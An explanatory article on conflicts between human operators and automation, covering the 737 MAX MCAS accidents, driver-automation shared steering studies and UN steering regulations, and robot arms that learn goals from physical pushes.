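Once triggered, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. A single command could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. Commands were smaller at higher speeds because the stabilizer has more effect then. When the angle of attack decreased again, MCAS reversed the trim it had added.

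Either pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset the software. If the measured angle of attack was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer by the full amount from its current position, however long the pilot had trimmed. This logic was presumably based on the idea that a pilot who has just trimmed has finished one manoeuvre, so a high angle of attack afterwards belongs to another. With a vane stuck at a high reading, each correction by the pilot allowed another MCAS command. If the pilot had never used the trim switches, MCAS would have issued only one command, leaving the pilot with a heavy control column.

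### Lion Air 610

A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's replacement vane sensor, and the fault had already appeared on the previous flight. That crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches, as the checklist for a runaway stabilizer required, and flew on to their destination. According to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, the crew left an incomplete entry about the defect, which nobody fixed.

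The next crew did not use the cutout switches. MCAS activated repeatedly, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. An unsigned web account, *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the first officer was pulling back with 103 pounds (47 kilograms) of force near the end. KNKT's summary calls MCAS "undisclosed", so the pilots were opposing a function they did not know the aircraft had.

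Nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised runaway-stabilizer procedure if they met these conditions. The accompanying warning, as recorded in the accident archive BAAA, described repeated nose-down trim and some of the alerts that might come with it. Ethiopian Airlines sent the information to its pilots through an electronic document system. The BEA, which helped with the Ethiopian investigation, objected that this system gave the airline no way to check that pilots had read and understood the information.

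### Ethiopian 302

Seconds after the Ethiopian aircraft left the ground, the reading from its left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right vane showed about 15. The captain's column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall. Messages about disagreement between the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes appeared within seven seconds, but the BEA thinks the crew most probably never saw them. A caution light for the vane's heating also came on. None of these alerts concerned the stabilizer. The aircraft type also had a message for disagreement between the vanes, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

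The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, and it stayed on for about half a minute. The false reading had also corrupted the autopilot's minimum speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate, and then it disconnected. Four seconds later the flaps finished retracting. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, both conditions for MCAS were met.

The table shows the trim from that moment on. The figures come from *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators, the EAIB. One unit is about one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

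| Time (UTC) | Trim input | Duration | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS, nose-down | 9 s | 2.1 (from 4.6) |
| 05:40:14 | Captain, nose-up | 2 s | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS, nose-down | 7 s | about 0.4 (calculated) |
| 05:40:28 | Captain, nose-up | 9 s | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew switch off electric trim | | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS, nose-down | no movement | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Crew restore electric trim, two short nose-up inputs | brief | 2.3 |
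| 05:43:21 | MCAS, nose-down | 5 s | 1.0 |

The first four rows show one full cycle and the start of another. MCAS reduced the trim by 2.5 units, and the captain restored 0.2 with a two-second press of the switch. That press triggered a second MCAS command five seconds after he let go. This time he held the switch for nine seconds, which cut the command short and restored all the trim it had removed, but not the rest of the 2.5 units lost to the first command.

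MCAS also trimmed faster than the pilot could. In seven seconds it moved the stabilizer 1.9 units, or 0.27 units per second, and he needed nine seconds to undo this, a rate of about 0.21. At that rate, removing a full MCAS command takes 12 seconds of continuous trimming. A pilot who reacted within three seconds would lose 0.8 units, need about four seconds to recover them, and then have five seconds before the next command. Someone who knew this could have kept countering MCAS for a long time. But any trim the pilot doesn't recover carries over to the next command, and over the whole flight MCAS moved the stabilizer down by 5.7 units while the crew moved it up by 2.1.

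The crew pulled back on the control columns to counter the nose-down trim. At the end of the first activation, the captain was pulling with about 41 kilograms of force according to the EAIB, or 45 to 57 according to the BEA. Even the lower figure is well over twice the 15 kilograms at which the A300's autopilot disconnected in most modes. While the electric trim was off, the pull averaged 43 kilograms for two and a half minutes. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did.

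Switching off the electric trim ended the conflict but left the stabilizer where it was, as the late disconnection at Moscow had. It also disabled the pilots' own trim switches, which drove the same motor, so they could trim only by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer tried this at about 340 knots and reported after a few seconds that it was not working. Engine thrust was still at its take-off setting, and the aircraft kept accelerating.

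The crew then seem to have turned the motor back on, probably so that their trim switches would work again. They pressed the switches only briefly, and MCAS acted for the last time. Within seconds the nose dropped from just above the horizon to almost eight degrees below it. EAIB gives the peak pull on the control column after this as 50 kilograms in its summary and 82 in its history of the flight. The recording stopped 23 seconds after the last activation began.

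### The dispute over the crew's part

AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* gives EAIB's probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, which was acting on a false reading. The BEA and the American NTSB both objected, complained that EAIB had left their comments out of the report, and published them separately. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* says the errors the NTSB listed all tended to blame Boeing and clear the Ethiopian state-owned airline, its pilots and the airport authority. A former NTSB investigator quoted in the article had no doubt that MCAS played a major role.

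The BEA wanted EAIB to add the crew's actions to the causes, especially those before the first MCAS activation, but did not ask it to remove MCAS. The stall procedure required when the column shakes begins with holding the column firmly and switching off the autopilot and automatic thrust. The captain instead kept trying to engage the autopilot, and the automatic thrust stayed on. The BEA also faulted the crew for trimming too little and for not reducing thrust when the speed became excessive, since speed increased the forces on both the column and the hand wheel.

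The point about trim is the most relevant to the conflict, and the figures support it. Holding the trim switch until the column went light would have restored the aircraft's balance, whatever MCAS did five seconds later. Crews who flew the sequence in Boeing's engineering simulator told investigators that it felt instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed, but they were expecting trouble. The BEA also thought the first officer, who had 361 flying hours, was overwhelmed from the moment the column began to shake. Yet he twice suggested the cutout switches less than 40 seconds after MCAS first acted, so he had taken in some of the information the airline had sent out.

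Even if a competent crew could have coped, the design should not necessarily have counted on it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded from the aircraft's previous flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could resolve the problem. Of the three crews known from these investigations to have faced it, one did. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, KNKT found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses followed industry guidelines but were wrong. By 2020 the FAA had changed its position and required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a special procedure.

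### The column cutout, a detector that MCAS bypassed

Earlier 737 models already had switches for this kind of conflict. The switches were linked to the control column and cut off electric trim when the pilot moved the column far enough against it. For example, if the stabilizer was trimming nose-down and the pilot pulled back far enough, the trim stopped.

The cutout is about as simple as a conflict detector can be. It compares the direction of the trim with the direction of the column, and a pilot's first response to a falling nose is to pull back on the column. Unlike the A300's force threshold, the cutout stops only the trim.

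MCAS sent a signal that let its nose-down commands bypass the cutout switch, which would otherwise have stopped them when the pilot pulled back on the column. The bypass was necessary because MCAS was designed to add nose-down trim while a pilot was pulling back in a tight turn or near a stall. In normal use, MCAS opposed the pilot's pull deliberately, but this was not an intent conflict because the pilot could still fly the turn and only the feel of the column changed. Opposition between the column and stabilizer therefore looked the same whether MCAS was working as designed or acting on a broken vane.

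Boeing resolved the ambiguity by bypassing the detector for all MCAS commands. Without the bypass, the first activation on the Ethiopian flight would very probably have stopped almost at once, because the captain was already pulling when it began. A narrower exemption might have been enough, since one command supplies the heavier feel for one manoeuvre. A second command, issued while the pilot is pulling and has just trimmed nose-up, is much harder to explain as normal operation. The computer received the pilot's trim signal but used it only to time its next command.

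### Why this was not cancellation

MCAS accumulates nose-down trim against the pilot, so its chart of stabilizer position resembles that of the integral controller in the first section, but the trim has a different cause. The Nagoya autopilot trimmed because the first officer's push kept the aircraft off the go-around path, and he could have ended the conflict at the start by letting go.

The Ethiopian crew had no such way to remove the condition that triggered MCAS. The system responded to the reading from a damaged vane rather than holding a target pitch or height, and no ordinary change in pitch would have brought that reading below the threshold. Its commands had a fixed size, so they did not grow when the captain pulled harder. If he had let go of the column, the nose would have dropped and the faulty reading would still have triggered MCAS.

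MCAS also responded differently to the two kinds of opposition. Pulling on the column had no effect on it. Using the trim switch interrupted it for as long as the pilot held the switch, and then it resumed. This resembles the "resist and then resume" response, except that MCAS resumed from the new position with a fresh command. It did not use either kind of opposition as evidence that its reading might be wrong.

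This was a dispute over a fact, because giving both sides the same correct information would have resolved it. MCAS would not have activated if it had received the true angle of attack. The pilots and the software had opposite goals only for the position of the stabilizer.

### What Boeing changed

The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020 on condition that operators installed new software and made other modifications. Under the main changes to MCAS, which Boeing had summarised a year earlier, the system acts only if the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes agree, it responds only once to a false reading, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA's review describes the changes in detail.

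| Change | How it works | What it detects or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of both vanes | Turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time | Detects a sensor fault |
| One activation per event | Allows at most 2.5° in total until the angle of attack has fallen | Limits harm |
| Maximum command limit | Turns MCAS off if the stabilizer has moved too far since the first activation | Limits harm |
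| Cross-check between flight computers | Shuts off trim commands if the two computers' calculations disagree for a total of one second | Detects a computer fault |
| Column cutout in software | Blocks automatic trim that opposes the elevators | Detects a conflict, but exempts nose-down MCAS commands |
| Vane-disagreement message, now on every aircraft | Appears when the vanes differ by more than 10° for over 10 seconds | Reports a sensor fault |
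| Speed trim failure light | Lights when MCAS and the related speed trim function are off | Reports the loss of a function |

Comparing the two angle-of-attack vanes would have kept MCAS off on the Ethiopian flight, where their readings differed by as much as 59 degrees, but the comparison does not factor in the pilot's actions. If the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one vane, it uses only the other. The FAA accepts this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and because even then MCAS could make only one command.

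The two limits matter most when the fault detection fails. The original MCAS could keep adding trim until the elevators could no longer counteract it. Now it must stop while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. A pilot may still have to hold the column against unneeded trim, but has time to work out the cause.

The software also now responds differently to pilots' trim inputs. Pressing the trim switch still pauses MCAS, which may then finish the rest of its single command, but releasing the switch no longer allows another command. Once the angle of attack has fallen, MCAS returns the stabilizer to the position set by the pilot's trimming instead of the old one, so in this narrow respect it uses the pilot's input to determine where the stabilizer should be.

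The revised checklists address the two difficulties that the Ethiopian crew had. The runaway stabilizer checklist used to have a description that fitted continuous movement better than intermittent movement. It now covers any uncommanded stabilizer movement that does not suit the flight conditions. Its steps include reducing the force on the column with electric trim and controlling speed with the thrust levers, with a note that the hand wheel turns more easily at lower speed. US airline pilots also had to complete special training before flying the aircraft again.

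Only the software column cutout compares the automation's actions with the pilot's. It backs up the mechanical switches in case they fail, and to avoid interfering with them, it trips only when the pilot opposes the trim slightly more than the switches require. It still exempts MCAS, for the same reason as before. If both angle-of-attack vanes gave the same false high reading, pulling back on the column would still not stop the first nose-down command, and the aircraft would depend on the limits on MCAS to keep that command survivable.

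## Shared steering in cars: measuring opposed torques on one wheel

In a car with lane keeping, the driver's hands and an electric motor can both turn the same steering wheel. Sensors can record the torque, or turning force, that each applies and its direction. An intent conflict is therefore easier to measure here than in the two aircraft, where the pilots' pull and the automation's trim acted on different surfaces. One newton metre (Nm) is the torque that a force of one newton produces at the end of a one-metre lever.

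In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time, and each can sense the other's torque through it. In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. The review *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) also describes *indirect shared control*, in which a computer blends the driver's steering angle with its own and sends the result to the road wheels. This suits cars with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, and the driver does not feel the automation's effort.

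The main argument for sharing the wheel is that people supervise machines badly. A driver who only watches gets bored and distracted, and then needs time to take over in an emergency. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which continuous feedback through the wheel worked better than switching between automatic and manual control, and also reduced drivers' workload. The drawback is that the driver and the automation can steer against each other at any point in the drive.

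### A driver who leaves the lane on purpose

Lane-keeping systems usually steer toward the middle of the lane, so they resist a driver who swerves around a pothole just as they resist one who drifts.

In *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2017) simulated a dangerous version of this conflict, in which the driver has seen an obstacle and the automation has not. The car travelled at 72 km/h under indirect shared control. Its final steering angle was a weighted average of the driver's and the automation's commands, and the weight given to the automation's command was its authority.

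When the driver and the automation were following the same path, giving the automation more authority kept the car closer to that path and reduced the driver's effort. But when the automation failed to detect an obstacle, giving it more authority made the driver steer more, and the car still avoided the obstacle less well, because the automation kept pulling it back to the old path.

The driver's effort grows quickly as the automation gains authority. Suppose the driver needs a final steering angle of 10 degrees to the left while the automation commands 5 degrees to the right. If the automation has 30 per cent of the authority, the driver must turn the wheel about 16 degrees. At 70 per cent, the driver must turn it 45 degrees, because each degree has less effect on the final angle and there is more of the automation's command to cancel.

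The simulated driver was a mathematical controller that knew exactly how the automation would respond. Li and colleagues also simulated a driver who did not allow for the automation. This driver steered less and did even worse at avoiding the obstacle. Their model predicts that a driver who realises they have no authority at all will stop steering. Real drivers probably fall between the two models, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

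Li and colleagues then added a detector that calculated how a driver who intended to follow the automation's path would steer, and compared this with the actual steering over a sliding one-second window. Ordinary errors go both ways and largely cancel out, but a driver who intends to follow a different path steers consistently to one side. When the average difference reached 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) at the steering wheel, the driver's authority rose from 30 to 70 per cent.

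The detector reacted one second after the driver's intention changed, and the car travelled 20 metres in that time. With a lower threshold, the detector would have reacted sooner but switched by mistake more often. The driver's steering input also dropped abruptly at the switch, which Li and colleagues regard as a flaw still to be fixed.

By the test in the first section, this was a dispute over a fact, since the automation would presumably also have steered around the obstacle if it had detected it. The detector could not distinguish this from a driver preferring another path, but it did not need to make that distinction in the time available.

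### Twenty-four drivers and a hidden failure

In May 2026, George, Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology published *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, which reports an experiment with real drivers in a similar situation. They wanted to know how far drivers feel in control of a partly automated car, and which measurements reflect that feeling. Meaningful human control is the principle that automation should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that at least one person should be responsible for what it does.

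The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel with a motor that could push back. The simulated car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane country road. On each drive of about 100 seconds, participants had to overtake nine slower vehicles while five others came towards them. Each participant drove once manually, then four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control, in random order.

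Once during every automated drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had failed to detect them. It gave no warning, and the car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and that they had to step in when it behaved unsafely.

In the haptic mode, the automation kept applying torque whatever the driver did. In the traded mode, it gave up control as soon as the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 Nm. Once that torque had stayed below 0.2 Nm for more than a second, the automation gradually resumed control and returned to its pre-recorded path. Unlike the robot arm in the next section, neither mode used the driver's correction to choose a better path.

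### Multiplying the two torques

George and colleagues measured conflict by multiplying the driver's torque by the automation's and reversing the sign of the result. They counted only torques above 0.2 Nm that opposed each other:

conflict = −(driver's torque × automation's torque)

Torques of +1.5 and −1.0 Nm have a product of −1.5, so the conflict is 1.5. If both torques have the same sign, such as +1.5 and +1.0 Nm, the formula gives −1.5. Negative values do not count as conflict, so the measure is zero. The table gives two more examples.

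| Driver's torque (Nm) | Automation's torque (Nm) | Conflict (Nm²) | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | The two sides oppose each other |
| +1.5 | +1.0 | 0 | Both turn the wheel the same way |
| +3.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | The driver easily overpowers the automation |
| +0.1 | −3.0 | 0 | The automation easily overpowers the driver |

The measure is small unless both sides are pushing, which helps to filter out noise and light contact. But it doesn't show which side is overpowering the other, since the first and third rows have the same score although the driver has a much easier time in the third. A more serious problem, shown in the last row, is that the score is zero when the driver has barely begun to resist or has given up, even though the automation is controlling the steering.

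The score is also zero when the driver wants something different from the automation but applies no torque. The driver may be waiting to see what the car will do, or may trust it more than their own judgement. Indirect shared control can hide a conflict completely, because the automation applies no opposing torque to the steering wheel. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the driver and the automation were steering towards different paths, but the product of their torques on the steering wheel would have been zero.

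The measure can also register a conflict where there is none. A driver who is only holding the wheel resists when the motor turns it, and a firm grip could exceed 0.2 Nm even if the driver doesn't object to the turn. The conflict over the motorcyclist was a dispute over a fact, like the phantom braking in the first section, but a driver who wanted to return to the lane later than the automation did would have produced the same kind of reading.

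### What the drivers did and felt

George and colleagues predicted eight differences between the two modes and found four of them. The table gives each difference in standard deviations so that quantities measured on different scales can be compared. A positive number means a higher value in traded control. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the modes did not differ, and the researchers accepted results with p-values below 0.05.

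| Measurement | Traded compared with haptic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | +1.33 | below 0.001 |
| Driver's highest torque | +0.57 | below 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Number of takeovers | −1.37 | below 0.001 |
| Average torque conflict | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Rate of steering reversals | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | −0.10 | 0.36 |
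| Deviation from the automation's path | −0.10 | 0.48 |

Drivers reacted sooner, used less force and kept a longer time margin to the motorcyclist in haptic shared control than in traded control, which supports the argument for keeping the driver's hands active. The two largest differences need some caution because the researchers defined the start of a reaction or takeover differently in the two modes. In the haptic mode, it was when the conflict measure rose above zero, and in the traded mode, it was when the driver took authority from the automation. A driver holding the wheel firmly in the haptic mode could therefore have "reacted" as soon as the motor began to turn it. The shortest time to collision does not depend on these definitions, and it showed a smaller benefit.

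After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. The statements covered control, responsibility, safety, trust, whether they understood the automation, whether it understood them, and whether the two were working together. The researchers tested 15 predicted links between these ratings and the measurements, and confirmed only one. Drivers felt less understood by the car when the torque conflict was higher, with a slope of −0.34 and a p-value of 0.001. That result would remain significant under a strict correction for 15 tests, which would lower the significance cut-off to about 0.003.

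The car followed a fixed path with fixed settings, so it wasn't inferring what drivers wanted. George and colleagues point out that drivers can feel understood because the automation's behaviour happens to suit them. The torque measure is therefore useful for tuning a car to feel cooperative, but a low reading is weak evidence that the car has identified what the driver wants.

In another result that went against the prediction, drivers who reacted later felt more in control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. In a looser, exploratory analysis, higher torque conflict in the haptic mode was also associated with a stronger feeling of control (slope 0.39, p = 0.01). If that holds up, drivers may sometimes take winning a struggle with the automation as a sign that they are in control,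 and a designer who relied only on ratings of control could miss the conflict.

The same exploratory analysis suggested that drivers in the haptic mode felt safer and more in control, trusted the car more, understood it better and felt more like they were working with it. The modes did not clearly differ in how well the car seemed to understand the driver. Ratings of responsibility were high in both. In written answers afterwards, some participants described torque against their intention as taking control away from them, and one said that being forced into certain moves made them feel less responsible.

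George and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. Participants could not be hurt, which makes people take more risks, and they did not control their speed as real drivers do. The 24 participants came from Delft's student and research community, and may have been too few to reveal weaker links. Each rating used a single question to measure a complex idea, and drivers who felt in control may not have had enough of it. The researchers deliberately left out features of more advanced systems, such as warning sounds and paths that adapt to the driver. They present the results as a first test of their method and do not claim that haptic control is better in general.

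The torque conflict was also averaged over a whole drive, so a few seconds of hard opposition beside the motorcyclist could disappear among many small corrections elsewhere. This may be one reason why the modes did not differ. George and colleagues recommend examining single events in future work. A detector in a real car would have to do this anyway, because it has to respond during the drive.

### Who should yield?

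In every automated drive at Delft, the driver was right about the motorcyclist and the automation was wrong. George and colleagues leave the opposite case to future work, such as when the car has detected a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. A driver may also drift out of the lane while falling asleep, and automation that always yields would then let the car leave the road. If the automation never yielded, though, the car would hit obstacles the automation had failed to detect.

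Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, simulated a compromise. In their hardest case, the driver and the automation have both detected an obstacle but aim to pass it on opposite sides. This is a true intent conflict, because they would oppose each other even if they had the same information. Each acts roughly like a spring that pulls the wheel towards its target angle, and a stiffer spring pulls harder.

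When the two springs were equally stiff, the torques cancelled out and the wheel stayed almost straight. The driver's target angle was 1 radian and the automation's was 0.9 radians the other way, so the wheel would settle halfway between them, at 0.05 radians or about 3 degrees. A real car would then head more or less straight for the obstacle that both were steering to avoid, so following either target alone would have been better than averaging them.

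This case also shows the weakness of a fixed torque threshold. With a firm driver, each side would apply about 0.95 Nm at that point, and the Delft measure would show a conflict of 0.9. The simulated weak driver and the automation matched to them were both ten times less stiff, so each would apply only about 0.095 Nm. The measure would then read zero, even though the wheel would be in the same place and the two sides would disagree just as completely.

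In the adaptive version, the automation adjusted its stiffness to the driver's. When the driver held the wheel firmly, the automation became less stiff, the wheel followed the driver and the opposing torque fell. When the driver's grip was weak, the automation stiffened and moved the wheel closer to its own angle, but the opposing torque rose. Izadi and Ghasemi had some reason to treat a weak grip as insufficient, because without automation their weak driver missed the intended steering angle by 0.23 radians on average, compared with 0.04 for the firm one.

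But a firm grip does not mean the driver is right. A startled driver may grip hard and steer the wrong way, while an alert one may hold the wheel loosely a moment before swerving. Izadi and Ghasemi, not the automation, decided that it should yield to the firm driver. They assumed it could estimate the stiffness of the driver's arms, and they set it to ignore its own steering error with the firm driver and the driver's error with the weak one.

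Other designs assign control according to how dangerous the situation is. Under a rule described by Wang and colleagues, the car responds only to the driver while the driver behaves safely, and the controller takes over when the driver behaves dangerously. Between the two, a preset formula blends their commands. This works well when the driver is asleep and the automation detects the road correctly, and it could also help an awake driver who has overlooked another car.

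One objection is that the automation has to judge the danger using its own sensors. If it has missed an obstacle, the driver's swerve looks like an unexplained move out of a clear lane and perhaps into oncoming traffic. The rule would then take control from the driver just when the driver's information is most valuable. A second objection is that the driver of a partly automated car remains legally accountable, and it is hard to justify blaming someone for a crash after the car has overpowered them.

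Resistance from one side can also make the other resist more. In one family of designs that Wang and colleagues review, each side anticipates the other's input and tries to neutralise it. This can turn a small difference into a large effort, as in the first section's model of two opposed controllers. But Li and colleagues' model predicts that a driver who learns that pushing has no effect will stop pushing. The torque conflict would then disappear even though the driver and the automation still disagreed.

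The evidence best supports a system whose resistance the driver can feel but always overcome with little effort. The resistance warns an inattentive driver and barely delays an alert one. A sleeping driver and an alert one can apply the same torque, so the car needs other evidence to tell whether the driver is awake, such as where they are looking and whether they respond to an alarm. An awake driver could still make a serious mistake. A car that can overrule such a driver might prevent some crashes, but the simulations here do not show how it could do so without also overruling a driver who has seen something the car has missed.

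### The UN rules on driver override

The UN's vehicle regulations contain a similar rule. Carmakers need approval under these regulations to sell a type of vehicle in many countries. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including systems that guide a car along its lane or correct its steering when it is about to leave the lane. The driver must be able to override this assistance at any time by a deliberate action.

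The negotiators had to decide how much force that action should take. A draft from 2016 required manufacturers to suppress "excessive intervention", such as too much steering torque, so that the driver could still steer. In its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), the international carmakers' association OICA asked for objective thresholds instead. The limit under discussion was 50 newtons. In a bench test by OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA, all participants agreed that drivers could easily handle this force and that it suited every category of automatic and corrective steering.

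Fifty newtons is about 5 kilograms of force, a third of what disconnected the A300's autopilot in most modes. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, it produces a torque of 9.5 Nm, nearly 50 times the Delft takeover threshold. The Delft threshold was the torque at which the automation let go, whereas 50 newtons is the most force a driver should need to overcome it. A car could resist with 40 newtons and remain within the limit, but even a manageable force may delay a driver who needs to swerve at once.

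UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect in September 2024 and covers systems that continuously assist with both steering and speed while the driver supervises. It defines driver override as any action with the brakes, accelerator, transmission or steering by which the driver temporarily intervenes in the assistance. Under the regulation, only the driver is in charge of the vehicle, and the system must assist "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time". The word "temporarily" would allow the system to resume its old target afterwards, as the traded mode at Delft did.

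Regulation 171 relies on monitoring and warnings to deal with a driver who may be asleep. The system checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver does not respond to its warnings or take the necessary action, it brings the car to a complete stop. In effect, the driver has priority when they act but loses control of the car after staying inactive for long enough. According to the regulation, the monitoring picks up physical signs and cannot directly detect whether a driver is mentally disengaged.

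The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a proposed second series of amendments to Regulation 171 that went to the UN's vehicle forum for its June 2026 session. The proposal covers manoeuvres that the system initiates, both away from highways and while it is not asking the driver to keep their hands on the wheel, and would strengthen driver monitoring. A separate draft would let systems stop asking for hands on the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

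Two smaller proposals from May 2026 are directly relevant to conflict. The UK wanted manufacturers to describe what their system does if it detects that the driver has become disengaged during a manoeuvre. France wanted them to give test laboratories a way to identify exactly when a system begins to intervene, for example from a signal on the car's internal network. Investigators could use that signal to tell whether the driver or the automation acted first.

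Steering torque is less useful for detecting conflict when the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver's torque is then zero, and so is the Delft measure, however strongly the driver disagrees with the car's path. The first measurable sign of conflict may come only when the driver grabs the wheel, and by then the car may already be well into the manoeuvre they want to stop.

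## A robot arm that treats a push as information about its goal

When drivers in the Delft simulator took the wheel briefly and then let go, the car went back to its pre-recorded path. Robot arms that work beside people usually do much the same after a push. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed that the arm instead treat the push as evidence that its objective is wrong and change the objective. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, extended the method. Their running example is an arm that carries a cup of coffee from a cabinet to a table while a person sits nearby.

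### An arm that gives way like a spring

The usual design is *impedance control*, which Hogan proposed in 1985. The arm behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to a point moving along its planned path. In the simplified version that Losey and colleagues ran on their robot, the motors' effort is

effort = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned speed − actual speed)

K is the spring's stiffness and B is the damper's strength. The formula has no running total of past error, so the arm has the same "resist and then resume" response as the proportional controller in the first section.

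A soft spring makes contact safer, but someone who wants the cup closer to the table has to hold the arm down for as long as its planned path is too high. Losey and colleagues review other designs, in which the arm stops, goes limp so that the person can guide it, or becomes less stiff as the person pushes harder. In these designs too, the arm carries on with its old plan after contact ends.

### Weights that only the person knows

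The alternative starts from a model of what the person wants. Each path has *features*, such as the cup's height above the table, its tilt or its distance from a laptop, which Losey and colleagues scale from 0 to 1. Each feature has a weight, and the reward for a path is the weighted sum of its features minus a penalty for human effort:

reward = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + … − λ × (size of the push)²

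The constant λ sets how much the person dislikes pushing. Only the person knows the weights, so the robot starts with a guess and plans the path that scores highest under it. If the guess is wrong, the arm follows the wrong path even though nothing is broken.

The robot then needs a *likelihood*, which is the probability of a particular push under each possible set of weights. Losey and colleagues assume that people push in ways that roughly, but not perfectly, increase their reward:

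probability of a push, given the weights ∝ exp(total reward that follows from the push)

The total assumes that the robot will act on the correct weights from then on. Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the robot's earlier belief. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to the person not caring about height and 0.1 to the person wanting the cup low. Someone pushes the arm down, and this push has a probability of 0.6 if they want the cup low and 0.1 if they don't care. The new probability that they want it low is

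(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

One push has raised it from 10 to 40 per cent.

### Why a disturbance teaches the arm nothing

Losey and colleagues point out that treating pushes as random disturbances amounts to choosing a uniform likelihood. Every push then has the same probability whatever the weights are. With a probability of 0.2 in both cases, the calculation becomes

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.1

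The belief has not changed, and no number of further pushes would change it. This is the first section's definition of a disturbance, expressed in probabilities.

This can happen even when the likelihood isn't flat. Light gusts of wind may be more common than strong ones, but someone's preference for a low cup doesn't change how common either is, so the probability of the gust cancels out of Bayes' rule. A push counts as a disturbance because the designer has assumed that it is unrelated to the person's goal. The same force could count as information about the goal if the designer assumed otherwise.

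### From one push to a new path

The full calculation is too slow for an arm that has to respond while someone is holding it. Losey and colleagues therefore keep only the most probable set of weights and compare whole paths instead of individual movements. They also have the robot plan as if no more pushes were coming, so that it never relies on human help. In a simple simulated task, these shortcuts made the robot perform only slightly worse. Its normalised regret, which measures how much reward it missed, was 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a fuller solution.

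A push lasts only a moment, but the person presumably wants more than a kink in the path. The robot therefore bends its planned path in the direction of the push, as if the path were an elastic band with fixed ends:

intended path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push over neighbouring points on the path, and μ sets how far the path bends. The bent path is the robot's estimate of the one the person would have preferred.

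Next, the robot looks for weights that make the intended path score as far above the planned one as possible, with a penalty for moving far from the old weights. For a single feature that differs by D between the two paths, it maximises

change in weight × D − (change in weight)² / (2 × rate)

The maximum is where the change in weight equals rate × D. Doing this for every feature gives the update rule:

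new weights = old weights + rate × (features of the intended path − features of the planned path)

The robot plans a new path with these weights and follows it using impedance control. If the rate is zero, the robot learns nothing and the method reduces to ordinary impedance control.

A simpler option is to adopt the bent path as the new plan without learning any weights. Losey and colleagues simulated this with an arm that carried coffee over a laptop. Each push changed the path only locally, so the person had to keep correcting it. The arm that learned weights avoided the laptop without help after four pushes. Learned weights also apply elsewhere in the task, so an arm that someone has pushed closer to one table will move closer to a second table too.

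The robot always replans the path from its starting point, although replanning from wherever the person is holding the arm would be quicker. Replanning from there would remove all of the spring's resistance, which also lets the person feel where the robot plans to move the arm and whether it needs another push.

### How a push can tilt the cup by accident

A push on an arm with seven joints rarely changes only one thing. Suppose the robot gives one weight to the cup's height above the table and another to its tilt. Both weights start at zero, the rate is 1, and the planned path is simply a short one. The person pushes the arm down and twists it slightly.

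| | Height above the table | Cup tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Intended path | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Difference | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| New weights, all features updated | −0.3 | +0.1 |
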